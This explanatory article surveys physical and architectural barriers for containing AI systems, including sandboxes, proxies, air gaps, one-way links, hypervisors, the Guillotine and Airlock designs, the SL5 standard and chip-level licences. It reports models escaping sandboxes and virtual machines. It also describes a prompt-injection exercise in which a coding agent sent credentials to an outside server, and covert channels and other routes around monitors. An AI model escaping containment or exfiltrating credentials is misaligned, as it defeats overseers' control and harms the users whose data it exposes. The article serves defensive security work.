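# Hardware and Architectural Barriers for Controlling AI Systems

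## What are hardware and architectural barriers, and what are they for?

In the control of artificial intelligence (AI), a barrier is a physical or architectural separation that limits what an AI system can reach or do, whatever the system's goals. Examples include a computer disconnected from every network, a data line whose hardware can carry traffic in only one direction, a processor that keeps one program out of another program's memory, and a chip that stops working unless someone renews its licence. Architectural separations are those that engineers build into the structure of a system, often in software.

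AI developers put barriers around models they are still testing and products they sell. Computer scientists worked on the underlying problem of how to run a program without trusting it long before there were AI systems that needed to be confined.

One example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes software by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results, with little human help between steps. It needs files to work on, login credentials to submit finished work to a shared repository, and usually a network connection to download the libraries its code depends on. Each kind of access carries a risk. The agent might overwrite files unrelated to its task, send private data to a stranger's server, or use the credentials to act in its owner's name.

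Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes how the company restricted its coding agent, Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent change files in the project's directory and blocks changes elsewhere. All network traffic must leave through a proxy, a program outside the agent's restricted environment that checks each destination against a list. In the cloud version, the real credentials also stay outside that environment, and the agent holds a substitute with limited scope. When the agent submits code, another proxy checks the substitute and the details of the request, such as whether the code is going to the permitted branch of the repository. Only then does the proxy attach the real credential and pass the request on.

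Engineers call such an enclosure a sandbox. It is a restricted computing environment, usually a software one, in which a program runs apart from other systems. Limits on file access and network access work only together. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out any secret key it could read if its network access were unrestricted. If only its network access were limited, it could tamper with files in the surrounding system to regain that access.

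### Barriers, alignment and monitoring

Developers have two other broad ways to address the same harms. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Monitoring means watching a system's actions or reasoning so that people or other software can notice harmful behaviour and stop it. For example, a well-aligned coding agent would leave its owner's credentials alone, while monitoring might trigger an alert if the agent tried to access them. A barrier would keep the credentials out of the agent's sandbox, so the agent could not take them from there.

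Training shapes only what a model tends to do, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). The company tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 tries. Monitoring can also fail. Users who had to approve actions by Anthropic's coding agent one by one approved roughly 93% of requests, and gave each one less attention as the number of requests grew. An automated checker that took over some of this work caught about 83% of the actions in which the agent overreached.

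Barriers fail differently from training. A barrier may stop every attempt until somebody finds a flaw in it, and after that it may stop none. So the claim that a system "cannot" do something is true only if the barrier's own parts work. Security engineers call these parts the trusted computing base, which includes all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the barrier to hold. A fair comparison with a 5% failure rate in training would require the probability that the trusted computing base contains an undiscovered flaw, which is much harder to measure.

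In practice, using one approach changes how much the others are needed. After Anthropic sandboxed its coding agent, permission requests fell by 84% in internal use, so people had less to watch. Monitoring often needs its own barrier. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) discusses tripwires, automatic monitors that shut a system down when they detect something dangerous. A system with full control of its hardware could remove its tripwires, but an internal barrier can prevent that and can also keep the system from learning what tripwires there are.

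Isolation sometimes interferes with monitoring, though. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, ran inside a virtual machine that contained the agent but also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Business customers asked Anthropic why their software could not do so.

A barrier also does nothing about harm that an AI system can do without crossing it. The coding agent can still ruin every file in the project directory, or write subtly bad code that a person later installs somewhere important. Developers have to rely on alignment and monitoring to address these harms.

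### What a barrier limits

It helps to sort barriers by what they restrict: information coming in, actions and information going out, or computing resources.

Restrictions on incoming information are probably the least familiar. Babcock and colleagues reasoned that a system trying to get out would benefit from personal details about its researchers, books on psychology or negotiation, and manuals for the machine it runs on. Developers choose what a confined system learns from, so they can withhold more from it than a company can usually hide from outside hackers. But withholding information makes the system less useful. A coding agent that had never seen an operating-system manual would code poorly, and a system meant to learn human values needs much of the same material that would help it manipulate people. Developers now train their models on enormous quantities of public text, so they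 can withhold mostly local facts, such as the layout of a test environment. Incoming restrictions also keep out web pages and files in which attackers plant instructions, which matters more for current products.

Most everyday engineering concerns what goes out of an AI system, including both actions and information. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies the isolation of models under test along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it can run code), host (what stops the model from escaping to or compromising the underlying computer), and network (which external systems it can contact). Actions and information are grouped together because they are often the same thing over a network. When the coding agent sends a request to a server, it takes an action and also gives the server information.

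A cap on computing resources (processor time, memory and chips) limits how long an AI system can work on a problem and how many copies of it can run. One advantage is that nobody has to judge in advance which actions are dangerous. But a cap that blocks a harmful job can also block a useful one, because both may need the same chips.

### What enforces a barrier

Barriers differ just as much in what makes them hold. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world, and it works because the path does not exist. Other barriers rest on a hardware rule: a circuit permits some operations and has no means of performing the rest. A one-way link, also called a data diode, is a connection of this sort, whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. The remaining barriers rest on software structure, in which a program outside the AI system's control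 handles each request. For the coding agent, the possibilities look like this:

| What the barrier limits | Physical absence of a connection | Hardware rule | Software structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information coming in | No network; staff bring in chosen files by hand | One-way link that carries data only outward | Filter on the pages and files the agent may read |
| Actions and information going out | No network | One-way link that carries data only inward | Proxy with a list of permitted servers |
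| Computing resources | Few chips in the machine and no link to others | Chip that stops without a renewed licence | Caps on memory and running time |

Software barriers are generally cheaper and easier to adjust than physical ones, but they have a larger trusted computing base. Many systems combine the two. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into separate virtual machines, relies on access levels that the processor enforces, but it is also a complicated program in which people keep finding bugs. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at had critical vulnerabilities reported in the previous two years.

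Babcock and colleagues thought an air gap, which physically disconnects a system from outside networks, was insufficient even in a laboratory, where disconnection is easy. An air-gapped system could still falsify the tests that researchers run on it, interfere with the monitoring equipment, or alter the hardware in ways that outlast the experiment. Babcock and colleagues advised combining methods from as many different categories as possible, so that a bug in one does not defeat the containment as a whole.

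Cost limits how far anyone follows such advice. Babcock and colleagues defined light containment as measures simple and convenient enough for researchers who do not expect to build anything dangerous, such as firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines. Medium containment, which might use specialised hardware, adds costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is for a system that might find any flaw that exists. Examples are allowing the system only a few yes/no answers, running it entirely in encrypted form, or putting its data centre somewhere very inaccessible. Babcock and colleagues expected that a developer in a race would not accept heavy containment, because doing so would mean falling behind.

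### The dangers that barriers address

Developers build barriers against three dangers: a system that acts against their wishes, people who misuse it, and theft of the model.

According to a theory in the older literature, an advanced AI with almost any goal would develop subgoals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, and would therefore have reason to evade human control. The behaviour that companies have described so far is often more mundane. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, apparently because they were trying too hard to be helpful, and warns that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An advantage of barriers is that their designers do not need to decide which of these accounts is right.

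Misuse includes both deliberate harm and carelessness, such as when a user tells the coding agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. Anthropic treats outside attackers, who act through the files and web pages an agent reads, as a separate category. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects them in all these cases. But misuse is probably the danger barriers handle worst, because users have legitimate access, and a harmful request may need no more access than a harmless one.

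Theft matters because a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Babcock and colleagues expected that a laboratory with a working prototype of human-level AI would attract espionage, and they also worried that an employee might deliberately release the system for ideological reasons. A narrow outgoing connection hinders both a thief and an escaping system. But an insider may have the authority to widen the connection, in which case the barrier has to restrict the staff as well as the machine.

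### From confinement to containment, 1973–2017

The problem entered computer science with *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is to constrain any program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. Preventing the program from keeping memory between runs and from calling any other program is sufficient. Lampson named this total isolation and judged it impractical, since even innocuous requests to the supervisor (roughly, the operating system) can leak information.

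He therefore let a confined program call others, provided that each of them was either trusted or confined as well. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and it deserves trust only if it blocks every path out. Lampson divided the paths into three groups:

- Storage channels are places such as files, where the program can write something that an unconfined program later reads.
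- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is meant to have. His example was the bill for the service, in which a few bits or tens of bits could hide.
- Covert channels are things that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine. Another program can read a message from that effect, perhaps very slowly, however small the effect is, so long as it is not zero.

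Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For those on the list, he proposed letting the customer dictate what the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels, and having the supervisor enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. He conceded that enforcement might take substantial resources, and offered a less demanding alternative of tolerating some leakage but limiting its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

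Lampson's program had an untrustworthy owner and no aims of its own. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy later applied the same rules to confined AI systems, which might look for channels themselves.

By then, confinement already faced a well-known objection. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that, given some years of its own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. In Lampson's terms, the prisoner escapes through a legitimate channel.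 Thicker walls would not prevent this, because the masters keep the prisoner for its advice.

One response is to make that channel very narrow. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed the oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. The danger presumably depends on what answers it can give. Ten yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different messages, which leaves little room for persuasion. A coding agent has a much wider channel, because its answers are thousands of lines of code that people then run.

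Much of the later discussion uses vocabulary from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6*, explains that capability control limits what an AI can do so that it poses no threat, whatever its motivations. Motivation selection tries to give the AI benevolent or at least harmless motives, which is close to what people now call alignment. Capability control includes more than barriers. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists boxing (minimising contact between the AI and the world), stunting (limiting its abilities or its information), incentives and tripwires. Boxing works through barriers, and so does stunting when it withholds information or hardware. Incentives instead work only on a system that wants the reward, and tripwires are a form of monitoring.

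Bostrom also treated the two approaches as compatible. The companion summary, *Superintelligence 14*, gives oracles as an example of motivation selection, because a designer can try to build a system that is motivated only to answer questions. It adds that physical containment would combine well with this, since the AI would be trapped and would also have no desire to leave.

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues published guidelines that applied these ideas to specific software and hardware. They used "containment" for the barriers that stop an AI from falsifying tests, gaining resources or breaking into other computers, and they stated that it is not a long-term solution. In their view, it lets developers test systems while working on more robust properties that would make containment unnecessary. One such property is corrigibility, which means that a system helps its makers correct it, or at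 least does not resist.

Developers have already relaxed barriers before reaching that point, meaning they have given systems some or all of the access or powers that the barriers had denied them. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access was now routine. The company made that choice about its own systems, based on its own evidence. People still disagree about whether barriers can last as AI systems grow more capable, when it is safe to relax one, and who should decide.

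## How do network and machine isolation work, and what does each leave open?

The air gap is the strictest barrier in ordinary use. Data can cross it only manually and under human control, according to the standard definition reproduced in AKIT's *air gap (2)*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary. In practice, somebody copies files onto a removable device such as a USB drive and carries it across, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes.

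An air gap does not depend on a program, so it has no software flaw for an AI system to find. Instead, the owner mainly has to trust the staff who carry drives across the gap, the drives themselves, and the machines inside, one of which might contain a forgotten wireless card.

An air gap still allows a lot of work. Developers can train and test a model behind it if all the data and tools are already there. A coding agent could work all day on a copied repository, though a person would have to bring in each new library and take out the finished code.

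Those deliveries are also the main remaining risk. A document that comes in can contain instructions planted by an attacker, and code that goes out can contain a flaw that nobody notices until it runs somewhere important. A working computer also gives off radio signals and varies in its power use, and nearby equipment can sometimes recover data from these emanations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists both leaked emanations and digital access to air-gapped networks among the threats to AI developers.

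### One-way links

A one-way link automates data transfer in one direction. The hardware needs software that copies databases across and imitates the servers that programs normally communicate with, according to *unidirectional gateway*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute.

The imitation is necessary because most network programs wait for replies. A program sending a file normally waits for the receiver to confirm each part, but a one-way link can't carry the confirmation back. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, lists reliability without acknowledgements among the things an installer must plan for.

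The protection a one-way link provides depends on its direction. An inward-only link lets researchers supply a confined system with fresh material while nothing leaves by that route, but planted instructions can still come in. An outward-only link lets researchers read the system's results and logs as they appear and prevents an outside attacker from sending it anything, but the model file itself could leave through the link.

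Software at either end of a one-way link cannot reverse the flow, however badly it fails. The owner still has to trust that the hardware works as described, that someone installed it the right way round, and that no other cable connects the two sides. A developer who wants traffic both ways can install two links facing in opposite directions, but the safety of that two-way connection depends on the software that inspects the traffic.

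### Stored copies of the web

Many tasks require looking things up. A developer can download web pages in advance, put them on a server inside the barrier, and point the AI system's search and browsing tools at that server. A request then returns either a saved page or an error and never reaches the live site. Companies similarly keep internal copies of software libraries for their programmers.

A system with a stored copy of the web can read and search the same pages every time, which makes tests easier to repeat. It cannot check today's prices, log in to an account, fill in a form or write to anyone. Developers may accept these limits when testing a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause that year for research runs whose tools could reach the internet.

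The missing route to the live internet isolates the system, and the stored copy only makes that isolation more practical. The machine that refreshes the copy therefore needs the most care, because it interacts with both the internet and the confined system. If it fetches missing pages at the confined system's request, it acts as a proxy, and those requests can carry information out. OpenAI reports that it has reconfigured its research environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable.

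Stored pages can also contain text that somebody wrote to mislead an AI system. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, prescribe a procedure for all outside data, which would cover a stored web copy:

1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems.
2. Automated detectors look for poisoned training data, attempts to override a model's safeguards, and similar content.
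3. Data that passes can move inside. Data that fails goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.
4. The organisation records which version of the detectors examined each item, so that it can scan old data again when the detectors improve.

Detection is the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues call it an open research problem and say the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. A stored copy is therefore much better for controlling outgoing data than for cleaning incoming data.

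### Networks with a list of permitted destinations

A looser arrangement, used for Claude Code, lets the AI system contact live services on a proxy's allowlist. The system can use current data, call a paid service or submit work to a shared repository, which covers most of what commercial agents do.

Anthropic concluded that a list of allowed destinations is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter, which was its original view, because the agent can use every function that a listed service offers. The company learned this from its office agent, Claude Cowork, which must contact Anthropic's own servers to work. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could lead the agent to upload a user's documents to somebody else's Anthropic account. The proxy let the traffic through because Anthropic's servers were on the list. Anthropic then added a check that accepts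 only requests carrying the credential of the agent's own virtual machine.

So the developer has to trust the proxy, the people who write the list, and everything that the listed services can do. For example, an AI system with access to a site where anyone can post can reach anyone who reads that site. Anthropic also found that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, but the proxy it had written itself had failed. OpenAI has tried to rely less on any one part. It says it designed its newer network controls so that an attacker who compromises a single workload or supporting service does not gain access to the internet or to other internal networks.

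Even an imperfect list of permitted servers can stop actions that training fails to prevent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that, among routine instructions, told it to send login credentials to an outside server. The agent complied in 24 of 25 trials. The request came from its own user, so it had little reason to refuse. If the outside server was not on the list, the network would have blocked the transfer even when the agent complied.

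### Virtual machines

A virtual machine restricts what a program can do to the computer it runs on, whereas the barriers described so far restrict what a computer can communicate with. A virtual machine's network access can range from none to unlimited. Software called a hypervisor gives the program an imitation computer with its own operating system, files and list of running processes. Nearly all ordinary software works inside a virtual machine.

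In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine can access only two folders on the user's computer: the one the user selected and a settings folder. Anthropic lets administrators make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine, but kept code execution inside. It judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network.

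A virtual machine has a large trusted computing base, which includes the hypervisor, the processor, usually the host operating system, and the devices that the hypervisor emulates, such as a display or a disk controller. Even a seemingly harmless device like a display gives the agent more code to attack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester from the security firm Trail of Bits who tested the model GPT 5.6-Cyber against ordinary virtual machines. The model escaped often enough that the tester concluded an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

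A hypervisor with fewer features isolates better. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes the tester's result for Firecracker, a hypervisor built for security that exposes as little code as possible. The agent froze the machine but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time.

### Guillotine

A smaller hypervisor still shares processor cores (the units that execute instructions) with the program it confines. The two take turns on a core, and each leaves traces in the core's caches and other internal parts. The program can sometimes infer what the hypervisor was doing by timing its own operations. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) worry in *Guillotine* that a malicious AI system could use such traces to learn how its enclosure works and later escape. They propose designing the hypervisor and the hardware together to prevent this.

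Guillotine gives a machine model cores, which run only the AI system's code, and separate hypervisor cores, which run only the supervising software. The hypervisor cores have their own memory, which has no wiring to the model cores. But a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and alter its memory, advance it one instruction at a time, erase its internal traces or cut its power.

A model core also has no direct access to disks, network cards or GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic). To use one of these devices, it writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself, puts the result in the shared area and signals back. The hypervisor can record, block or change anything that passes through these channels, which Mickens and colleagues call ports.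 A hardware limit on signals stops the model from overwhelming the hypervisor with requests.

After start-up, the hypervisor cores lock the model cores' memory so that no new program code can run there, to stop an AI system from rewriting itself into something more capable. The lock would presumably also stop a coding agent from compiling and running its own programs on those cores, so the agent would have to send them through a port to another machine. A Guillotine hypervisor also identifies itself to every computer it contacts and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, so that confined models cannot improve one another.

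The physical part of the design assumes that all of this may fail. An administrator's console, connected by dedicated wiring, can put the system at any of six levels:

1. Standard: the model sends and receives through its ports as usual.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs.
3. Severed: the model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it.
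4. Offline: every core loses power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables, reversibly.
5. Decapitation: the switches damage the cables, so that somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

The software can move the system only to stricter levels. Seven administrators control the console, and at least five must agree to relax the level, but three can tighten it. An AI system that had won over four administrators therefore could not loosen its own restrictions or stop the other three from tightening them, but one that had won over five could do both. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. A broken wire would also take the system offline, so the design gives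 up some reliability for safety.

Guillotine exists only on paper. Mickens and colleagues built no hardware and measured nothing, so nobody knows how much slower a model would run if every request to a GPU had to pass through a hypervisor core. The design also depends on several things besides its chips:

- Inspectors have to check the hardware regularly, including for new equipment that a model has persuaded a technician to add.
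- Somebody has to prove mathematically that the hypervisor software is correct, which is slow work.
- Governments have to require developers of dangerous models to use such a system, because it costs more to run.

The hardest requirement is probably the misbehaviour detector, which alerts the hypervisor when something is wrong. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box and include it in the trusted computing base. They mention several existing methods that could serve, such as screening a model's outputs or interrupting its internal processing, but do not say how well any would need to work. At the standard level, a harmful message that the detector misses leaves through a port like any other.

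Schneier (2025) wrote in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* that many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical means of enforcement, and that Guillotine suggests some. That seems a fair description of Guillotine's contribution.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, addresses a narrower problem and has a working prototype. Commercial agents usually run under a supervisor, a program that checks their file and network requests, holds their credentials and keeps a log. If the agent takes over the operating system the supervisor runs on, it can change the supervisor's rules and edit the log. Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines and uses the hardware to keep them apart.

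Both are confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware (built-in software) protect each machine's memory even from the host computer's operating system and hypervisor. Airlock uses Arm's version of this technology.

The user first gives the supervisor lists of the network addresses the agent may contact and the files it may read or write, along with any credentials it needs. The supervisor and the agent run in separate virtual machines, and each machine has a policy that identifies the other by a fingerprint of its starting software. The firmware checks that the policies agree and that the fingerprints match. It then opens an area of memory that only these two machines can use, and removes any memory that the agent's machine shared with the host computer. Nobody can change the policies after that.

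From then on, the agent's network and file requests go through the supervisor's machine. When the agent tries to open a web page, the supervisor checks the address and opens the connection itself. As in the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the real credentials. The agent's whole file system also sits behind the supervisor's machine, which checks each file request that reaches it. Even an agent that gained complete control of its own virtual machine would still have to send its network and file requests through the supervisor.

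The supervisor's machine also sends a log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger stores its record, since nobody can undo a connection. The machine sends file records about every two seconds. If an attacker took over the supervisor as well, the earlier log would survive, apart from a few seconds of file accesses and some unencrypted traffic.

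No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that the design works and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the features in software. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each. Airlock increased the average task time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%. Local processing took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model to respond. The outside ledger added about another 3.8 seconds per task.

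Data moved between the two virtual machines 51–70% more slowly than between two programs in the same one. Even so, the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second, faster than the 2.5 that the board's network card can manage. The slowdown was more noticeable when saving small pieces of data to disk one at a time, where throughput fell by 35%.

These figures measure only speed. The case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design, which assumes that the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine work correctly. That machine contains a complete Linux kernel, so the trusted computing base is not tiny, although the agent can reach it only through a narrow interface. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and the misuse of permitted services, so Anthropic's problem with its list of destinations could recur here. They also say that Airlock reduces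 covert channels but does not eliminate them. An agent colluding with the host computer could still signal to it through the timing of its actions.

In its tests, Airlock confined the agent's tools, files and connections on the user's side. The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on OpenAI's servers and received requests over the internet, so Airlock could not protect the model file from theft or restrict what OpenAI's staff did with the model. Guillotine would confine the model itself, in the data centre where it runs.

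### The SL5 standard

Protecting a whole organisation takes more than a secure machine. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on a scale from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, means security that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. In a draft standard dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI companies.

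The draft calls for an air-gapped network in which a company develops, trains and internally uses its most capable models. Smaller areas within it, called Weight Enclaves, hold the models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. AI systems that design and run their own research experiments do so elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges.

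Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect to each other directly over a network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave them. Data too large to send at that rate travels on encrypted physical media. The buildings need shielding against emanations, and the draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected areas. Two authorised people must be present there at all times. The chips that run the models should be able to block their host computer from accessing their memory, which current commercial chips do only in part.

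If the network spans several sites, the links between them cross the outside world, so they are not air-gapped in the strict sense and depend on encryption for separation. The draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can be secure against a state at all. If they cannot, training one model across several sites may be impractical. The draft mentions carrying updates between sites once a day on physical media, but calls the idea speculative.

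A company could not serve the public from such a network. Thiergart and colleagues envision a laboratory close to automating its own research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This first draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

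The draft mainly addresses the threat from human spies. It treats a misaligned model, which might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, as a form of insider threat to which many of the same defences apply. But it leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions.

### What a bandwidth limit protects

The speed limit on the enclaves greatly increases the time a model file would take to leave. A 2-terabyte file contains 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, so sending it over a line of 1 gigabit per second would take about 4.4 hours. At 100 kilobits per second, it would take about five years.

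| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 5 years |
| Small program | 1 megabyte | 0.008 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Short message | 10 kilobits | 0.00001 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.0000003 seconds | 0.003 seconds |

The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, and nobody has to judge which traffic is suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues point out that it assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. A model a tenth of the size would take six months to steal. The draft does not set a number for the limit.

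The limit also restricts legitimate work. At 100 kilobits per second, the line carries about 12,500 characters of plain text each second, or very roughly 3,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. That is enough for about 60 agents, each writing 50 tokens per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, sending out summaries of results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Moving those systems saves bandwidth but puts more software in the enclave with the weights.

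The bandwidth limit barely slows short messages. Ten kilobits, about 200 words of English, crosses the slow line in a tenth of a second and is enough for instructions to an accomplice or a persuasive note to an employee. An encryption key or the main idea behind a secret training method is even smaller. Slowing the line to one bit per second would make the 10-kilobit message take nearly three hours, but it would delay a useful answer of the same length equally.

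## Can limits be built into the chips?

A limit built into an AI chip goes wherever the chip goes, whereas the barriers described so far work only where they are installed. A thief who copies a model out of an enclave, or a developer who moves to a less careful data centre, escapes the air gap and the proxy. The most capable models need huge numbers of AI chips, and only a few companies supply them, so if those companies built in a limit, it could reach developers who would never have chosen it.

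Such a limit may also have to withstand the chip's owner, who may want to remove it and can take as long as they need to take the chip apart. An air gap, by contrast, relies on an owner who wants it there.

Some chip-level limits restrict who may run a model. A chip that works only for licensed companies is useless to a smuggler, but a licensed company can run anything on it. Other limits restrict how a model runs, for example by limiting its speed or preventing it from running without its safety filters. The mechanisms closest to practical use mostly restrict who may run a model.

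### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a short message that permits a chip to work until a set date. The issuer signs it with a private key, a secret number, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key that cannot produce new signatures. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe several versions. With a 30-day term, one cycle could go like this:

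1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip its own secret identity key and the public key of the licensing authority. That authority could be the manufacturer, a regulator or a group of governments.
2. Before the current licence runs out, the owner applies for another. The authority may first want an audit, or evidence of how the owner has used the chip.
3. The authority signs a message that identifies the chip, the permitted uses and the new expiry date.
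4. The owner passes the message to the chip, over a network or on a USB drive. Any change to the message would invalidate the signature.
5. The chip checks the signature, its own identity and the date, using a clock that the owner cannot reset, and keeps working.
6. If no valid licence arrives in time, the chip stops, or falls back to a short list of permitted uses.

Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. If the owner blocks a licence renewal, the chip shuts down.

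With a 30-day licence, an authority that wants to stop a dangerous system may have to wait 30 days for the licence to expire, which is too long if a coding agent is already deleting files. A one-hour licence shortens the wait, but an outage at the authority would soon stop every chip that depends on it.

A licence for general use restricts who may run a model. A licence can also restrict what the chip may compute, by covering only particular jobs, such as one very large training run. Neither kind of licence affects which files or websites an agent can reach.

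### Limits on linking chips

Developers train the largest models by spreading the work over many chips that constantly exchange data at high speed. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes chips with a hardware-enforced list of the other chips they may connect to. When a cable joins two chips, each would prove its identity with its key, and the link would open only if both are on the list, which would cap the number of chips in the group.

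The group's connection to everything else also has to be slow, because otherwise an owner could join many small groups into one large cluster. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the chips to verify the group's total outgoing bandwidth as well.

Suppose a company has 10,240 chips in 40 groups of 256. Each group could run copies of a coding agent all day, since the agents' code and messages are small. Training one huge model across all 40 groups would be much harder, because the groups would have to exchange huge amounts of intermediate results over slow lines. So the limit restricts the scale of a computation, whoever runs it, but not what the agents do with their access.

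Developers could partly get around the limit by building a large system out of smaller models that rarely need to communicate. Each group of chips would then appear to be running a separate model. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller components to perform worse, so a strict enough limit would still have some effect, but this is an intuition they have not measured. Training methods that need less communication would also weaken the limit.

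### Location checks

A location check relies on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its identity key. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent the message, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

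The result is usually precise only to the country level. It also depends on the identity key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from another location.

If the landmark only reports the result, the location check is a form of monitoring. It becomes a barrier if the chip enters a restricted mode unless it can show that it is in a permitted area. This would limit who can run a model by limiting where it can be run, but it would not constrain a misaligned model in an approved data centre.

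### Programmable guarantees

The FlexHEG proposal, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put all these functions and others into one device. Petrie and colleagues wrote it for ARIA, a British government research agency. An AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, similar to the way requests pass through separate hypervisor cores in the Guillotine design. The guarantee processor could also prove to outside parties, such as a regulator or a rival government, that the owner had followed a rule, without revealing the owner's data.

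Guarantee processors could, for example, verify compliance with a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic. Each processor counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to the result. If three devices contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the combined receipt shows 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The owner can then prove that the total is below 10<sup>25</sup> without disclosing the exact figure. The processors could also enforce the limit by blocking any step that would exceed it.

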